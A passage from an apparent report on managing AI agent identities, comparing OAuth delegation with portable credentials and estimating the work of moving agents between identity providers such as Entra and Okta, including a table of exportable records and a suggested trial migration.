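SpruceID asked NIST to build a demonstration comparing ordinary OAuth delegation with portable credentials on security, scale and operating effort. Until somebody publishes one, a company would take a considerable risk by moving its most important agents to portable credentials. It could try them first with an outside partner that doesn't share its identity provider, where OAuth is weakest.

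### An exit test

Whichever arrangement a company chooses, it should know what it could take with it if it had to leave:

| Record | What the company can usually take | What it has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's name, purpose and responsible person | A list | Match each agent to its new identifier |
| Workload credential | Often nothing | Create a new key or federation rule |
| Permissions | A description of each grant | Get approval again in each application |
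| Access rules | The text of the rules | Rewrite and test them in the new product |
| Stored application tokens | Often nothing | Reconnect each application |
| Logs | Copies | Keep a table linking old and new identifiers |

Differences between products slow some of this down. A company moving 250 agents from one Entra blueprint to Okta might have to replace a single shared credential with 250 separate keys and change how each agent signs in. An exported conditional access rule documents the company's policy, but Okta can't run it.

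As a rough estimate of the time needed to switch providers, suppose a company has 500 agents with four connections each, and each connection takes half an hour to rebuild and test. Rebuilding the connections would take 1,000 hours, and rewriting 40 access rules at five hours each would add 200. Three engineers each spending 30 hours a week on the move would need just over 13 weeks, plus any time spent waiting for vendors. Okta says Gartner predicts that an average global Fortune 500 company will have 150,000 agents by 2028. Rebuilding their connections at the same rate would take 300,000 hours, so a large company would need to automate it.

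During the move, many agents will have identities at both providers. The company should set up and test the new stop procedure before it moves any agents, then delete each old identity as soon as the new one works. Otherwise an analyst may disable one identity in an emergency and leave the other active.

A team can replace these guesses with measurements by moving ten test agents to a trial account at another provider and timing each step. The ten should include at least one that acts for employees and one that depends on another company's application. The engineers can use the old provider's administration pages on the first attempt, but on the second they should have only the company's exported copies, as they would after a suspension. If those copies don't show who is responsible for an agent or what it is allowed to reach, the company needs to export more while it still has access.
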